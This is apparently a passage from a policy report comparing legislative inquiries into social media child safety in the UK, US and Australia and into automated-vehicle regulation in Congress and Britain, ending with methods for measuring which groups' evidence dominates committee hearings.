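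The Act does little about the subject of the original inquiry. In summer 2024, false claims about the murder of three girls in Southport spread online and helped set off riots. A later Commons inquiry into these events concluded that the Act, even in full force, would have made little difference to the spread of the misleading posts (UK Parliament, *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*, 2025).

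### Three hearings and a stalled American bill

Zuckerberg did appear voluntarily before Congress on 10 and 11 April 2018. Nearly a hundred members questioned him for about ten hours, but each had only four or five minutes. When Senator Orrin Hatch asked how Facebook could survive without charging users, Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." He often promised that his staff would follow up on harder questions. The hearings did not lead to a federal privacy law.

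The hearing on 5 October 2021 had better evidence. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied tens of thousands of pages and given them to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose rules protect people who report wrongdoing to it. One internal slide stated that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls who already had them. Facebook replied that some of the research had involved only about 40 teenagers. It also said that, for 11 of the 12 problems studied, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

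Haugen's papers are good evidence of what Facebook knew and did not tell the senators who asked, but weaker evidence of how much harm Instagram does, because the researchers had asked teenagers for their own impressions and had no comparison group without the app. Four months after leading the hearing, Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to act against harms such as eating disorders and to open data to approved researchers. The timing suggests that the leak helped produce the bill, and the clause on researchers fits the problem Haugen had exposed.

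The Senate Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the heads of X, Snap and Discord to testify at its hearing on 31 January 2024, and US marshals served the subpoena on Discord's chief executive. Zuckerberg and TikTok's chief executive came without subpoenas. Zuckerberg stood and apologised to families whose children had suffered online. The most specific evidence that day was again internal correspondence, in which executives at Meta (formerly Facebook) had asked for more staff to work on users' well-being.

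On 30 July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, joined with a children's privacy bill, by 91 votes to 3. House leaders never brought it to a vote. Many Republicans feared that the duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent listed harms, would let federal officials decide which speech was harmful. Civil liberties groups and some Democrats feared that state attorneys general would use it against material for gay and transgender teenagers. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and a House committee's rewrite in September satisfied neither side. Speaker Mike Johnson declined to hurry a revised version through in December, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Three years of testimony had persuaded members of both chambers that children were being harmed, but had not persuaded them that the bill was the right remedy.

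Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, with only two House members opposed. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a request. These images differ from the design features that Haugen had described because the victims themselves held the necessary evidence and a court can usually recognise such an image.

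The dispute over the broader bill continues. On 29 June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). The act would require "reasonable policies" against certain harms, along with parental controls, some of them for AI chatbots. Its supporters dropped an allowance for what was technically feasible and agreed to let states pass stricter laws. Blumenthal, Blackburn and others still thought it too weak, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* quotes senators calling the House package "toothless". *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own version on 5 August. That version would require platforms to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors (MediaPost, *Senate Panel Advances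 Kids Safety Bills*, 2026). The two chambers must agree on one text before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, or start again.

### Australia's age limit

Australia's Parliament legislated a minimum age for social media after an inquiry that had not recommended one. Parliament appointed a joint select committee on social media in May 2024. The committee's terms of reference, in the Joint Select Committee on Social Media and Australian Society's *Introduction*, began with the use of age verification to protect children. The committee took 220 submissions, held ten hearings and reported on 18 November 2024. None of its 12 recommendations supported a minimum age, according to FST Media's *Joint committee stops short of recommending social media age ban*. It instead recommended a statutory duty of care, with risk assessments by the companies (Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*).

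By then, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had announced a minimum age of 16, with the support of the opposition leader, Peter Dutton. Parents, some newspapers and South Australia's premier had been campaigning for a limit, and an election was due within months. The government introduced its bill three days after the committee's report.

The Senate referred the bill to another committee on 21 November. Submissions closed the next day. The committee held one hearing, on 25 November, and reported on 26 November, before a transcript was available. According to the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024 [Provisions]* (2024), almost everyone who submitted evidence complained about the timetable. Parliament passed the bill on 29 November, 11 days after the joint committee reported.

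The evidence for choosing 16 was thin. Psychologists told the senators that they saw no proof that social media was safe for younger teenagers, and officials said that exhausted parents wanted a clear legal standard. But Susan Sawyer, a researcher on adolescent health, said the greatest harm appeared in girls aged 10 to 13 who used social media for more than two hours a day. Most of those girls were already under 13, the minimum age in the platforms' own terms, so her finding is stronger evidence for enforcing the existing limit than for raising it. Opponents of the bill cited a 2023 study from the Oxford Internet Institute that found no consistent evidence of significant harm to adolescents overall.

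Even so, the short inquiry may have improved the bill. The senators recommended that no platform be allowed to insist on a passport, another government document or the government's accredited digital identity service. Parliament added that protection two days later. Opposition members had demanded it too, so the committee may only have recorded an agreement the parties were already reaching. The government's formal reply to the report is dated June 2026, 18 months after the bill became law (Australian Government, 2026).

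Since 10 December 2025, the rule has required ten platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Reddit, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty, and anyone can still view public pages without logging in. In the first half of December the platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, published by eSafety, the online safety regulator.

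That total does not show how many children stayed or came back. In eSafety's study of more than 4,000 children and families, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent by March 2026. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* describes another study, in which more than 85 per cent of under-16s still used the restricted platforms, some through shared accounts. The second figure is higher partly because using a platform does not require an account. Both studies suggest that the law has modestly reduced the number of under-16s with accounts and has had much less effect on use.

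eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* describes how children got through. Some platforms let a child repeat the same age check until it gave a result of 16 or over. Some invited children who had previously declared an age under 16 to take a check and keep their accounts. The regulator learned part of this through legally enforceable notices, which it had sent to the ten platforms the day after the rule began.

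In June 2026 the government proposed to let the regulator compel board minutes and internal emails, and to double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million to A$99 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). The new powers would also reach other firms, such as age-check suppliers, whose records could be used to check the platforms' claims (AdNews, 2026, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*). In October Communications Minister Anika Wells said the regulator was using its new powers to prepare court cases over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Nobody had filed a case by 20 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*).

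### Free speech and privacy

Critics of these laws argue that a company facing large fines for harmful content will remove lawful content as well, because it loses almost nothing by deleting a post. Legislators have responded by regulating design, such as endless scrolling and notifications, instead of individual posts. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression rejected this distinction in her response to the KIDS Act. She argued that governments may pursue people who use a service to cause harm but may not "redesign the architecture of the places we use for speech". Her objection is stronger against limits on what a service recommends than against limits on night-time notifications, which do not restrict any particular message.

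An age limit raises a different problem because it stops children from speaking as well as from seeing harmful posts. The Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney group, argued before Australia's High Court in November 2026 that the law violates the constitution's implied freedom of political communication. Reddit brought its own challenge, on privacy as well as political expression, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). Wells answered that children have a right to be free from harm. Supporters add that under-16s can still use messaging apps, read public pages and talk politics elsewhere. But a teenager who can only read a forum has lost the part of the service that matters most to free expression, which is the ability to post.

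The privacy objection concerns adults too, because a platform cannot identify its under-16s without estimating everyone's age. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the KIDS Act would lead platforms to do this although it does not expressly require age checks. Companies that risk liability for users they "know" to be minors, he wrote, will turn to passports, driving licences and face scans. Australia restricts what platforms do with the data. Platforms must offer an alternative to government documents, may not reuse age data without voluntary and specific consent, and must destroy it after use. These rules reduce the danger but depend on companies obeying them, and a breach may come to light only after a leak. Biometric Update reported that in November 2025 an Australian Senate committee still had "deep reservations" about the privacy implications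 and asked for a six-month delay. The government only noted the recommendation.

The Institute of Public Affairs' *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* criticised the power to compel evidence as a licence for "fishing expeditions", because the Australian regulator could demand documents from third parties merely by believing on reasonable grounds that they were relevant. The Senate committee that examined the bill acknowledged a concern that the powers were broad enough to reach children and parents, according to MLex's *Australian Senate inquiry backs stronger enforcement powers for social-media ban* (2026). The committee still backed the powers, comparing them with those of other regulators (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). That comparison is a better answer to the complaint about companies than to the one about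 families, because a regulator investigating a platform rarely needs a child's own messages and could do without the power to demand them.

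## How industry framed the inquiries into automated vehicles

Social media companies tried to keep much of their evidence from legislators. The companies developing automated vehicles, which software can drive without a person at the controls, came to Congress willingly and proposed that it ask which laws were delaying a technology that they said would save lives. Industry framing occurs when a committee asks the question that companies proposed. This alone does not amount to capture, because the committee can still reject the companies' answer. But a committee that asks what is delaying a technology will probably hear less about whether the technology is ready.

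### The hearing of March 2016

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Hands Off* (2016) announced a hearing on self-driving cars for 15 March that year. The committee asked witnesses about their work, ways to "grow consumer adoption", and the government's role in promoting innovation, "including removing unnecessary hurdles". Four of the five witnesses worked for companies: Google, General Motors, the parts maker Delphi and the ride-hailing firm Lyft. The fifth was Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University.

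Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project (now Waymo), gave the fullest version of the companies' case. In *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson* (2016), he said that 23 states had introduced 53 bills on self-driving cars in two years, and that five had passed laws, all intended to help the technology but with no common definitions. He complained that federal standards required equipment that only a human driver needs, such as a rear-view mirror. He asked Congress to let the Transportation Secretary approve vehicles that were at least as safe as the existing standards required, even if they did not meet every standard.

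In *Hands Off*, Cummings (2016) supported research on the cars but called the companies "woefully deficient" in testing, or at least in publishing their tests. The cars had trouble with rain and could not follow a police officer's gestures. Google had advertised two million miles without an accident, a distance that New York's taxis cover in a day and a half. Cummings also wanted the federal government to lead, but by running a testing programme and making companies disclose their data before anyone certified the cars.

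It is hard to tell whether the committee got its question from the companies. The committee published the question before they testified, and the Transportation Department already shared the companies' view. In January, Secretary Anthony Foxx had promised to develop tools, possibly including new legal powers, to get the cars onto the roads safely. Senators could also ask about other things, and Government Technology's *Cybersecurity, Privacy and Safety Among Self-Driving Car Concerns Raised During Senate Hearing* reported that the issues in its title might slow Congress down. However, four of the five witnesses the committee chose had a commercial interest in removing hurdles.

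### The argument from human error

The companies and their supporters in Congress made an argument with four steps:

1. Human error causes 94 per cent of crashes.
2. Automated vehicles remove human error.
3. Delay therefore costs lives.
4. So Congress should exempt more vehicles from existing standards and stop states from making their own rules.

The 94 per cent figure came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. Between 2005 and 2007, NHTSA sent researchers to the scenes of 5,470 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. For each crash they normally recorded one "critical reason", the last failure in the chain of events leading to the crash. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) reports that the researchers assigned this reason to the driver in 94 per cent of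 crashes, and to the vehicle and the environment in about 2 per cent each.

NHTSA warned against reading the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. If a driver turned across a badly lit road and failed to see a speeding car, the researchers would probably record a recognition error by that driver, although better lighting or a lower speed might have prevented the crash. They also inspected vehicles only from the outside, so they could have missed internal faults.

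This warning was not repeated in Congress. At a late-2016 Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 114-659*), a senator said that 94 per cent of crashes were the result of "driver error". The U.S. Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, told Congress that the figure represented the "untold potential" of automated vehicles. In 2022 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal crash investigator, publicly criticised the use of the figure. The Senate committee used it again when announcing the 2026 hearing.

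Even if drivers did cause 94 per cent of crashes, software might make some of the same mistakes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, re-examined more than 5,000 crashes from the same survey as if every vehicle had been automated. It assumed that the vehicles would avoid crashes caused only by poor perception (23 per cent) or by a drunk, sleeping or otherwise incapacitated driver (10 per cent). IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) concluded that about two-thirds of crashes might remain if the vehicles took the same risks as people, for instance by driving too fast for the conditions.

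Reuters' *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows* (2020) reports that an industry consortium called this assumption wrong and said some 72 per cent of crashes were avoidable. That figure included crashes from speeding and breaking traffic laws. The two sides disagreed mainly about how companies would program the cars, which the survey could not settle.

Later crash data favour the companies, at least in Waymo's case. Kusano and colleagues compared its driverless cars with human drivers in 2024, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of liability claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports a later, independent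 comparison by the IIHS. Waymo also publishes its own running totals.

| Study | Driverless miles | Result compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer with any reported injury |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| IIHS, July 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes, but a higher rate in Austin |
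| Waymo, to June 2026 | Over 270 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

The IIHS result is the most useful because the institute does not sell the cars. It is a much larger reduction than the one-third the institute estimated in 2020, but the two figures measure different things. The earlier estimate assumed that every vehicle was automated, while Waymo's cars share the road with human drivers who can hit them. The most likely explanation for the larger reduction is that Waymo programmed its cars to drive more cautiously than people do, as the institute had recommended.

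These results cannot be extended to other companies or to every road. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Deaths are also too rare to measure well. By Waymo's count, its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 such crashes against an expected 58. But Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars drove, and one or two deaths more or less would greatly change the comparison.

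If some automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road leads to avoidable deaths. Researchers at the think tank RAND estimated in 2017 that allowing cars only 10 per cent safer than human drivers would, in most scenarios, save more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. But Waymo drove its 270 million miles without any new federal statute. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and no standard covers driving software, so a car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals needs no federal permission to drive itself. Existing law mainly delayed vehicles without those controls, along with services in states that restrict driverless cars.

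Other measures that save lives face delay too. In 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, pointed out that automatic emergency braking reduces injuries from rear collisions by 60 per cent (Cantwell, 2026, in *Sen. Cantwell Opening Statement*). If the committee had asked how to reduce road deaths, it would have had to compare automated vehicles with braking systems, safer roads and lower speeds.

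Exemptions from vehicle standards make sense where a standard requires equipment that an automated vehicle doesn't need, such as mirrors. Existing law allows each manufacturer up to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year, and regulators can learn from a larger number only if companies report what happens to them. Pre-emption, where national law stops states from making their own rules on the same matter, is harder to justify because software that drives a car falls under both federal and state authority. The federal government traditionally regulates vehicles, while states license drivers and write traffic laws.

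The companies' best point is that a car should not need different software in each state. But if Congress forbids state rules before NHTSA has written federal ones, nobody regulates how the software drives. A national safety standard would address the companies' complaint without leaving that gap, if it took effect before the state rules ended.

### Why the first bills failed

In February 2017 the chair of a House subcommittee opened another hearing by stating that human error accounted for over 90 per cent of accidents (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2017). The full committee approved the SELF DRIVE Act by 54 votes to none that July, and the House passed it by voice vote on 6 September. It would have allowed each manufacturer 25,000 exempt vehicles in the first year, rising to 100,000, and barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated driving systems.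 Companies would have had to submit safety assessments and write cybersecurity and privacy plans. The bill left out heavy trucks, as the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, had wanted.

The Senate version, the AV START Act, cleared the Commerce Committee in October 2017 by voice vote. Safety groups had played little part in the hearings. *Senate Hearing 115-279*, the record of the committee's June 2017 hearing, prints the statement of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety in the appendix, beside one from the car rental trade. These groups had more success outside the hearing room, where they argued that the bill would allow too many exemptions and block state rules before any federal standard existed. Their warnings became harder to dismiss in March 2018, when a test car belonging to Uber, another ride-hailing firm, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona.

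In a separate objection, trial lawyers wanted the bill to stop companies from forcing people hurt in automated vehicles to take their claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Passengers often accept a clause requiring this when they sign up for a ride-hailing app. The lawyers had a financial interest in lawsuits, but passengers also had reason to want a public trial, since it could force a company to disclose how its software had failed.

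Senate leaders gave the bill no time for a full debate, so its sponsors needed either every senator's consent or a place in a larger bill that had to pass. A few Democrats, including Dianne Feinstein and Richard Blumenthal, refused consent. The sponsors failed to get the text into a spending bill in December 2018, and it lapsed the next month. Both committees had accepted the companies' framing almost without opposition, but that framing left out who would pay when an automated car hurt someone, and the dispute over this helped to stop the bill.

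NHTSA acted without Congress. It had earlier invited companies to publish safety assessments, but in June 2021 it ordered them to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, and to report serious ones within a day. The agency used its long-standing powers to investigate defects, so the hearings had little influence on the order. In June 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline for serious crashes to five days.

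NHTSA's crash-reporting order carried penalties, unlike the voluntary schemes for reporting nanomaterials. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her down. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* could compare crash types across every company because all of them had to file reports.

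### The hearings and bills of 2026

Congress returned to the subject in 2026, when Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, announced that a hearing on 4 February would examine "how outdated regulations are holding back lifesaving technology" (*Hit the Road, Mac*, 2026). The announcement cited the 94 per cent figure, the patchwork of state laws, the needs of disabled people and American competitiveness, all of which Urmson had used ten years earlier. It is stronger evidence of industry framing than the 2016 notice, because the companies had clearly made these points first.

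| Witnesses | Senate, March 2016 | House, January 2026 | Senate, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Trade associations | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Law firm's government affairs adviser | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Academics | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety groups | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Across the three hearings, companies and trade associations supplied nine of the 13 witnesses, and only one witness came from a safety group. The January figures come from Vehicle Service Pros' *House Committee on Energy and Commerce meets to discuss automotive safety* (2026). The January hearing also covered car repair, which is why one of its two trade associations was represented. In February, the transport unions and the consumer group Consumer Reports had to make their case in writing (Regan, *Statement for the Record*, 2026; Consumer Reports, *Letter to Senate Commerce Committee*, 2026).

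Cruz told the February hearing that Congress's inaction was "no longer neutral" but unsafe, and that insurers resisted reform because fewer crashes threatened their premiums (Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*). The industry's association asked for a federal framework in that year's highway funding bill (Farrah, 2026, in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*). Cruz also called the bill the moment to act, but Cantwell doubted that it was the right place. Members of both parties wanted reassurance about jobs, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*.

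The House bill, again called the SELF DRIVE Act, would require more of companies than the 2017 version did. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026) explains that NHTSA would have to make manufacturers maintain a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. The safety case would have to cover matters such as how the vehicle responds to school buses and emergency vehicles. The bill would also require crash reports and allow vehicles without steering wheels or brake pedals.

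Pre-emption divided the parties again. In January, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told the subcommittee that the bill made a "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority" (Brooks, 2026). The subcommittee approved the bill on 10 February by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, though she still expected an agreement (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

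The 16 bills that the full committee approved in May did not include the SELF DRIVE Act. The committee did approve the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, by 48 votes to 1 (House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026)). As introduced, that bill would have reformed the exemption process. Exemption reform could therefore win support from both parties when a bill did not also restrict the states.

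Legislation on automated trucks got further. On 22 May the House transport committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion highway bill with a federal framework for automated commercial vehicles (Holland & Knight, 2026). It had not become law by mid-November. After the Democrats won the midterm elections, campaigners urged them to abandon the bill, partly because the campaigners thought it would put untested vehicles on the road. Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee from January, said he would not start from scratch (Wilson, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, 2026). Meanwhile the administration was preparing its own safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026).

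### The British route

In March 2017 the Lords Science and Technology Committee questioned the industry's priorities, reporting that the government was too focused on highly automated private cars when the first benefits might come in other areas such as farming and shipping. It found little hard evidence for many of the promised benefits, because most of the vehicles were still prototypes. It also worried that people who had stopped paying attention could not take control quickly in an emergency.

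Ministers kept to their policy and still expected large gains in road safety. Their 2022 policy paper used a British counterpart of the American figure, that human error contributed to 88 per cent of recorded collisions. But they dealt with compensation first, in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. Under the Act, the insurer pays anyone injured by an insured automated car while it is driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

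The same year, the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission to review the rest of the law. The commissions consulted three times, in 2018, 2019 and 2020. The first paper dealt mainly with safety and legal responsibility, the second with passenger services and the third with the whole proposed system. They received about 400 written responses from developers, insurers, lawyers, police, safety and disability groups, and members of the public.

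The commissioners asked specific questions, such as whether an automated car should ever mount the pavement to let an ambulance pass, or edge forward through a crowd. In January 2022 they published 75 recommendations. They left ministers to decide how safe the cars must be, because they saw it as a political question.

In a September 2023 report, the Commons Transport Committee urged ministers to legislate in the next session but found the government's proposed benchmark, a competent and careful human driver, too weak and too vague. A bill followed within two months. Ministers had already promised one in 2022, so the report could have affected its timing at most.

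The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, requires ministers to publish safety principles. These must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes British roads safer overall. Ministers added the first test in the Lords after peers pressed for it. Average drivers are sometimes drunk, tired or distracted, so this test is harder to meet than the averages in the American studies.

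The Act also divides responsibility between the company and the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the "user-in-charge":

| Matter | Responsible while the car drives itself |
|---|---|
| How the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light | The company that obtained the authorisation |
| Insurance, roadworthiness and children's seat belts | The user-in-charge |
| Taking over when the car asks, after enough warning | The user-in-charge |
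| Compensation for injured people | The insurer first, which may then claim from the company |

The user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives, and the company does not face the same driving offences. Regulators can instead fine the company, order it to correct the fault, or suspend its authorisation. Hiding safety information from regulators is a crime, and senior managers can also be prosecuted for it. If a vehicle has nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

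The main system needs further regulations, and ministers have aimed to complete it in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 they brought forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services to spring 2026.

### What the slower route could do

The Law Commissions could publish provisional proposals, hear objections, and revise them. A witness at a congressional hearing gets a few minutes with each member and seldom sees the clause that the testimony will affect. Consultation also let people object to details before any party had committed itself to a bill. In Congress, the argument about injured passengers came after both committees had voted, when the easiest way to win it was to refuse consent. Britain had enacted its insurance rule before the commissioners' first consultation.

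British companies also had more reason to accept conditions. The official code for trials required a driver or remote operator ready to take control, so firms needed the new Act to run a driverless business. American firms could already operate in states with permissive rules, and Congress could offer them only wider exemptions and relief from other states' rules. A British government with a majority can also usually pass its bill, while a single US senator can hold up a bill that has no floor time. The method of inquiry therefore does not explain all of the difference between the two outcomes.

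The British method was slow, taking six years from the start of the review to the Act. In the meantime, much of the evidence on how driverless cars perform came from American streets. The government unit that commissioned the review existed partly to promote the industry, and it framed the review around how the law should accommodate automated vehicles. It did not ask the commissioners to consider the peers' earlier question of whether private cars deserved so much of the government's attention.

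## Measuring whose evidence dominated

The dominant evidence in an inquiry is the evidence its conclusions rest on, and a count of witnesses may not reveal it. Companies and trade associations supplied nine of the 13 witnesses at three congressional hearings on automated vehicles, but by late 2026 Congress had still not passed the wider exemptions that companies had been requesting since 2016.

### Four measures

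Researchers can measure a group's dominance in four ways:

1. Share of witnesses: the people a group sent, divided by everyone who testified. Committees publish witness lists, so this is the easiest to calculate and the most common in research.
2. Share of speaking time or questions: how much of the session members spent on the group. This requires transcripts.
3. Share of citations: how often the committee's report refers to the group's evidence.
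4. Share of recommendations adopted: of the recommendations that the government accepted, how many the group had proposed.

Suppose a committee holds an inquiry into delivery drones. It hears 20 witnesses and asks 200 questions, its report cites evidence 100 times, and the government accepts five of its recommendations. The figures are invented:

| Group | Witnesses | Questions | Citations | Accepted recommendations it proposed |
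|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone companies | 12 (60%) | 90 (45%) | 25 (25%) | 1 (20%) |
| Officials | 4 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 35 (35%) | 1 (20%) |
| University researchers | 2 (10%) | 50 (25%) | 30 (30%) | 1 (20%) |
| Residents' groups | 2 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 2 (40%) |

The companies supplied most of the witnesses but won a fifth of the recommendations. If their one success was permission to fly over towns, while the residents won a complaints line and a curfew, the companies would still have got what they most wanted. The fourth measure is therefore also misleading unless somebody weights the recommendations by importance.

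British evidence suggests that the weighting matters. Meghan Benton and Meg Russell tracked the recommendations of seven Commons committees between 1997 and 2010. *Committee Hearings of the UK Parliament* (Geddes, 2018) reports that the government accepted 40 per cent of them. It accepted 55 per cent of those that asked for small changes but only 14 per cent of those that asked for large ones. Several groups may have proposed the same change, so acceptance does not show which of them persuaded ministers.

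The measures diverge in real cases too. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 written comments to US federal agencies on AI policy. Businesses sent the most comments, but in comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. These citations do not show which evidence the agencies used.

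### Who testifies in Congress

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022) is the largest study of witness shares, covering 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. Ban, Park and You compiled more than a million organisation names from sources such as lobbying records, political donations and lists of federal agencies. They assigned each organisation one of 18 types, such as corporation for Ford and non-profit for the Environmental Defense Fund, and matched the names to the witnesses by computer and by hand. Only 3 per cent of witnesses had no recorded affiliation. They later revised the dataset for *Hearings on the Hill*.

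The method classifies witnesses by employer, not opinion, so a professor who consults for a carmaker would still count as a university witness. Ban and colleagues wanted a measure that worked for every witness, and the usual way to estimate an organisation's ideology relies on campaign donations, which many organisations never make.

Federal officials were the largest group of witnesses throughout, at 25 per cent of the total. The share from universities and think tanks gradually rose, while the shares from local governments and membership associations fell. The House heard 29,665 witnesses in the two years from 1977. Congress now hears about a fifth as many as it did at its peak, although some recent records are missing. One likely reason is that Congress created more subcommittees in 1974 and cut many of them in 1995.

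The mix also depends on the committee. Officials dominate hearings on the armed forces, foreign affairs and veterans. Businesses have a larger share at the committees on agriculture, banking, small business, and energy and commerce, the last of which handles vehicle safety in the House.

Exploratory hearings favour individual companies, officials and researchers. Once a bill exists, committees turn to trade associations, unions and membership groups, whose reactions help members judge whether it can pass. Companies can therefore reach a committee while members are still deciding what the problem is, and are likely to do so earlier than unions.

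Hearings on bills also have more varied panels. Ban and colleagues measured variety by squaring each witness type's share, adding the squares and subtracting the total from 1. For the invented drone inquiry, this gives 1 − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.58. Four equal groups would score 0.75, and a panel of only companies would score 0. The score does not depend on which group is largest, so a panel with 60 per cent residents and 10 per cent companies would also score 0.58.

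Party control changes who gets invited. When the president's party does not control the House, the share of federal officials falls by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from universities and think tanks rises by about two points, roughly a fifth of its usual level. The drop in officials is concentrated in the president's priority subjects, which suggests that the majority wants to avoid giving the administration a platform. Democratic majorities call more unions and fewer trade associations than Republican ones, but the two parties call similar shares of researchers.

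Staff also affect whose evidence committees hear. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave congressional committees expert advice on new technologies until the new Republican majority closed it in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on it most (Energy and Commerce, and Science) with the others, before and after the closure. The share of researchers among the two committees' witnesses fell by at least 24 per cent relative to its earlier level. Finding a suitable scientist takes time and contacts, and Congress had cut committee staff in the same year. The comparison rests on only two committees, so something else particular to them could explain part of the fall.

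The same study measured speaking time using House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. Witnesses spoke about 1,923 words per hearing on average. Each extra turn to speak added about 67 words, and each extra witness on the panel reduced the others' totals by about 29. Through their questions, members therefore largely decide who gets the time.

A scientist could receive many questions at a hearing and still have little chance to explain the science. *Scientists in Congress*, a later study by Ban, Park and You, examines how members question witnesses from universities and think tanks, and distinguishes analytical questions from grandstanding, in which a member makes a political statement to the audience. Members of both parties grandstand more when they question researchers, particularly those from think tanks and on subjects that divide the parties. Republicans do so more than Democrats and ask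 fewer analytical questions, especially of university scholars. Members whose constituents have less formal education also grandstand more towards researchers.

### Who testifies at Westminster

Marc Geddes, a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh, classified 3,225 witnesses who appeared before 24 Commons select committees in the parliamentary session of 2013–14. His headline figure for the private sector is 10.7 per cent, but he counted trade associations as non-profit bodies. Adding them raises the business share to 17.1 per cent, almost the same as in Congress:

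| Type of witness | Congress, 1960–2018 | Commons select committees, 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Government and public services | 36.6% | 44.8% |
| Companies and trade associations | 17.0% | 17.1% |
| Universities and think tanks | 8.5% | 11.4% |
| Trade unions | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Members of the public | 2.8% | 0.4% |

The comparison is rough because the two studies sort witnesses differently and cover different periods. Still, it suggests that the vehicle hearings relied far more on business than is typical.

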